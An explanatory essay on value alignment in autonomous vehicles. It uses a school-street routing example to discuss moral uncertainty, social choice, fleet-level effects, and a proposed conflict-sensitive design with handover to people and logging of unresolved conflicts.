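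A developer may believe that one route is morally right without knowing which moral theory to trust. One proposal is to treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a version by the philosopher William MacAskill, who uses the term "choice-worthiness" for how strongly a theory favours an option. The developer could then pick the action with the highest expected choice-worthiness:

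EC(a) = Σ p(Tᵢ) × Wᵢ(a)

Here p(Tᵢ) is the probability that theory Tᵢ is correct, and Wᵢ(a) is the choice-worthiness of action a under that theory.

Suppose the developer assigns a 60% probability to a theory that adds up everyone's gains and losses, and 40% to one that protects people who get no benefit from the trip. The school street scores 3 points higher than the main road under the first theory and 4 points lower under the second. If a point is worth the same under both theories, the school street scores higher overall by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 points. But the two theories have no common unit. If a point under the second theory is worth two under the first, the school street scores lower by 1.4.

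The developer could try to fix this by scoring the options under each theory from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With only two routes, the school street scores 0.6 and the main road 0.4. Suppose there is also a 40-minute detour that avoids every residential street. It is 25 points below the main road under the first theory and equal to the main road under the second.

| Route | First theory (60%) | Second theory (40%) | Expected score |
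|---|---|---|---|
| School street | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Main road | 0.89 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The main road now ranks highest because adding a detour that nobody would take has changed the first theory's scale. The developer could set the scales in other ways, but would need a reason to choose one that the moral theories don't provide.

Dobbe and colleagues object that this approach assumes that two options are either equally good or one is better. The calculation would therefore hide parity if it existed. Gabriel objects that a person who does the calculation must still justify the result to people who give the theories different probabilities. The method is most useful when the answer doesn't depend on the scales, for example because every plausible theory rejects an option.

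### Reasonable disagreement

People can also disagree when they are all certain. A commuter may be sure that a public street is for everyone, while a parent may be equally sure that streets outside schools should belong to children at 8:30. Gabriel follows the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people will always hold different values. Even someone who found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everybody, and building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagree. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles, and discusses three options.

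One approach is to find principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Human rights are the main example. They would forbid an AV from treating a child's life as something a passenger can buy, but they don't determine which route it should take, because a careful AV can respect them on either one.

Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be a child at the school would want strong protection. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. This seems to favour the main road, but the people who live beside it may already have the most traffic and the least money to move away.

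The remaining approach is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method. The median can settle a vote about lane position, but routes don't lie along a line. Suppose there is also a back street that takes 18 minutes, and three people rank the routes:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | School street | Main road | Back street |
| Parent | Main road | Back street | School street |
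| Main-road resident | Back street | School street | Main road |

Two of the three prefer the school street to the main road, two prefer the main road to the back street, and two prefer the back street to the school street. Whichever route the AV takes, a majority would prefer a different one. Gabriel cites the economist Kenneth Arrow and later theorists, who proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

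A city could still settle the matter by a fair procedure, such as letting an elected council decide. The AV would then follow a legitimate decision, but the parent and the commuter would still have the same values.

### Goals that are too vague to program

Almost everyone agrees that cars should drive safely near schools, but a developer must still decide which streets count as near, at what hours, and how much danger counts as safe. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone can't remove this vagueness, and they describe three common responses to it.

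Some researchers treat uncertainty about which values a system should follow as missing information, and try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Others think that human values are too varied for any single specification, so people must be able to refuse a system. A third group thinks that each community settles for itself what a word such as "fair" means, and develops measures and standards for it. Dobbe and colleagues think that each response is incomplete, because learning preferences works badly where behaviour is hard to observe, refusal may not lead to anything better, and a shared standard can hide disagreement about what its words mean.

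Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from Chang but apply it to groups. An earlier version of their paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), quotes Chang's view that someone whose reasons are on a par has "the normative power to create new will-based reasons". A passenger could decide to be the sort of person who stays away from schools in the morning, and take the main road for that reason, but a company can't make such a commitment on the children's behalf. Dobbe and colleagues call hard choices that involve many people political, because those people have different interests and unequal power.

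Dobbe and colleagues look for these choices at every stage of development. If the map has no record of school hours, for example, the software can't learn to treat the street differently at 8:30 and 11:00, however much it learns about people's preferences. Once the AV is in service, an unhappy passenger can switch to another company, but a child who lives on the street can't avoid the cars. The child's family therefore needs some other way to object, and the developer has to treat the objection as a sign that the specification may be wrong. Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to keep open the option of not building the system.

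Dobbe and colleagues' approach works better as a list of questions than as a way to reach a decision. They recognise the tension between including enough people and settling on requirements that engineers can meet, but they don't say when consultation should stop or whose objection should prevail.

### How much does the gap matter?

An optimist about alignment could accept that values leave some choices open but think this rarely matters, partly because better facts remove many conflicts. Suppose the city builds a raised crossing and the burden on the school falls by two-thirds, to the equivalent of between 20 seconds and 2 minutes of the passenger's time. Saving 3 minutes now outweighs that burden on every reasonable valuation, so the AV should take the school street. Or the passenger might be happy to leave 3 minutes earlier and use the main road. The optimist is probably right about a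 large share of everyday cases, although better facts may also show that a burden is larger than anyone thought.

The optimist can add that many decisions don't need a single best answer. Gabriel mentions moral theories that require only that people have enough of certain goods. Gabriel also mentions "quantilizers", a proposed design that could make an AI system indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. If both routes are in the top tier, the AV can take either.

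That is a good answer for one driver, but it may not be for a fleet. A thousand commuters with different values might split between the routes, whereas a fleet with one setting sends all its cars the same way. If 270 AVs use the school street between 8:15 and 9:00, one passes every ten seconds on average. Each trip may have seemed acceptable only on the assumption that few other cars would do the same. The developer therefore has to ask whether the policy is acceptable for the whole fleet.

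A series of acceptable choices can also lead to a bad result. Suppose a fleet can reach the school street by two routes that are identical except that one is a minute quicker. The fleet starts on the quicker route, and a software update moves it to the main road, which is no worse. A later update moves it to the slower school street route, which is no worse than the main road. Each trip now takes a minute longer than it did at the start, with no benefit in return, although neither update looked like a mistake.

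The optimist's remaining point is that each choice has very small stakes. This is a good reason not to worry about any one call, but it doesn't justify settling every call the same way, because the effects add up. Suppose an AV makes 1,000 judgment calls a day, and each gives one second either to the passenger or to somebody outside. If the AV always favours the passenger, its passengers gain almost 17 minutes a day while other people lose the same amount. Across a fleet of 1,000 cars, that is 278 hours a day. If the AVs decided each call by a coin toss, the daily difference per car would typically be about half a minute, in either direction.

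Leaving the choice to a default still favors some values over others. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that no large-scale technology is neutral between values, because it makes some outcomes more likely than others. They want designers to consider this early, when the design is most open to change.

### Choosing within the acceptable range

Values can rule out many options even when they don't determine which one is best. A planner could reject any route that is worse than another on every reasonable valuation. In the example, this rules out the slower way of reaching the school street. It also rules out the 40-minute detour, because no reasonable valuation treats the burden on the school as worth more than 6 minutes. Machine ethics can make a good deal of progress on ruling out options without deciding which moral theory is true.

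The best method for choosing among the remaining options depends on the situation. Convention is best where road users need to predict each other. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) describes two vehicles that reach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. If each flips a coin to decide whether to go, half the time they will both go or both wait. A rule that the vehicle on the left goes first would work as well as the opposite rule, provided everybody followed the same one. A convention is less suitable for the school street, where it would not help anyone coordinate and the same children would bear the burden every day.

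If two residential streets are equally suitable, choosing between them at random for each trip spreads the burden by giving each about half the traffic. Chang's objection to coin tosses need not rule this out, because she objects to a coin toss justified only by how the options compare, and fairness between the streets is a further reason for one. But random choice would be a bad way to decide how much room to leave a cyclist, who would never know what to expect.

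Passengers can make the choice when the consequences fall mainly on them. Chang's idea of commitment fits these cases well, because the person who makes the commitment also lives with the result. On the school street, other people bear the burden, so letting passengers choose the setting would probably fill the street with cars.

A public decision is best when a burden falls on the same identifiable group every day. The city could close the school street to through traffic from 8:15 to 9:00, a rule that would bind human drivers as well as every AV company. Public bodies would have to reserve such decisions for the choices with the largest or most unequal effects.

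### Designing for conflict

Rakow and colleagues propose a way to build some of this into an AV. Developers would look for conflicts between values during design, decide which conflicts the AV may resolve by itself, and specify who resolves the others.

Developers begin with rough assumptions about what people value. They model typical encounters, search for situations in which goals conflict, show these to the people affected and revise the model. Rakow and colleagues give the example of cyclists who feel intimidated by cars that pass at a legal distance. Talking to them might reveal that noise or spray from a wet road matters as well as distance. The developers could then forbid close passes, relax the AV's goal of saving time, or add sensors that detect signs of discomfort.

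The results go into what Rakow and colleagues call a value-aligned operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain specifies the roads, weather and speeds in which an AV can drive safely. The value-aligned version also ranks the AV's goals and sets conditions for handing a decision to someone else. The AV treats goals that share a rank as incomparable. *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of punctuality and saving energy. Punctuality matters more on the way to an important meeting, saving energy may matter more on a leisure trip, and sometimes neither has clear priority.

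In their main example, a car on a highway balances emissions, travel time and smooth traffic, without ranking any above the others. The driver accepts a trip up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that the delay will exceed 20%, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands control to the driver.

The same rule gives a questionable result on the school street. The main road takes 25% longer, so the AV would ask the passenger, who has the most to gain from the quicker route. Rakow and colleagues also allow a handover to a remote operator or an oversight system, and either would be fairer for this decision. But remote staff can be overwhelmed, as Waymo's were during the San Francisco power cut, and choosing a lane position leaves no time to ask anyone. Rakow and colleagues require a fallback manoeuvre if no answer arrives,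 but someone has to choose that manoeuvre in advance too.

Rakow and colleagues propose a design but don't test it in an experiment. They represent the AV's moral obligations as an imaginary second agent, whose goals the AV should respect but can always ignore. The central question is how often the AV may ignore those goals before it counts as misaligned, and they don't know the answer. As a practical substitute, they suggest targets such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. An AV could meet that target by putting the environment first on a long, empty motorway, and still disregard emissions in every town.

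Their record-keeping plans are more convincing. The AV would log conflicts that it couldn't resolve or hadn't encountered before, along with enough context to explain them. If a cyclist complains and the log contains only speed and distance, nobody will discover that the problem was spray. The records would also go to the authorities that write the rules.

For the school street, a useful record would include the alternatives, the estimated burden on the school, the reason for the choice and the number of AVs using the street. With that record, an engineer could see that the slower version of the street was worse than a route the fleet had already used, and reject the second update. If the city later built the raised crossing, the operator would know that its reason for avoiding the street no longer applied, and parents could check whether they agreed.
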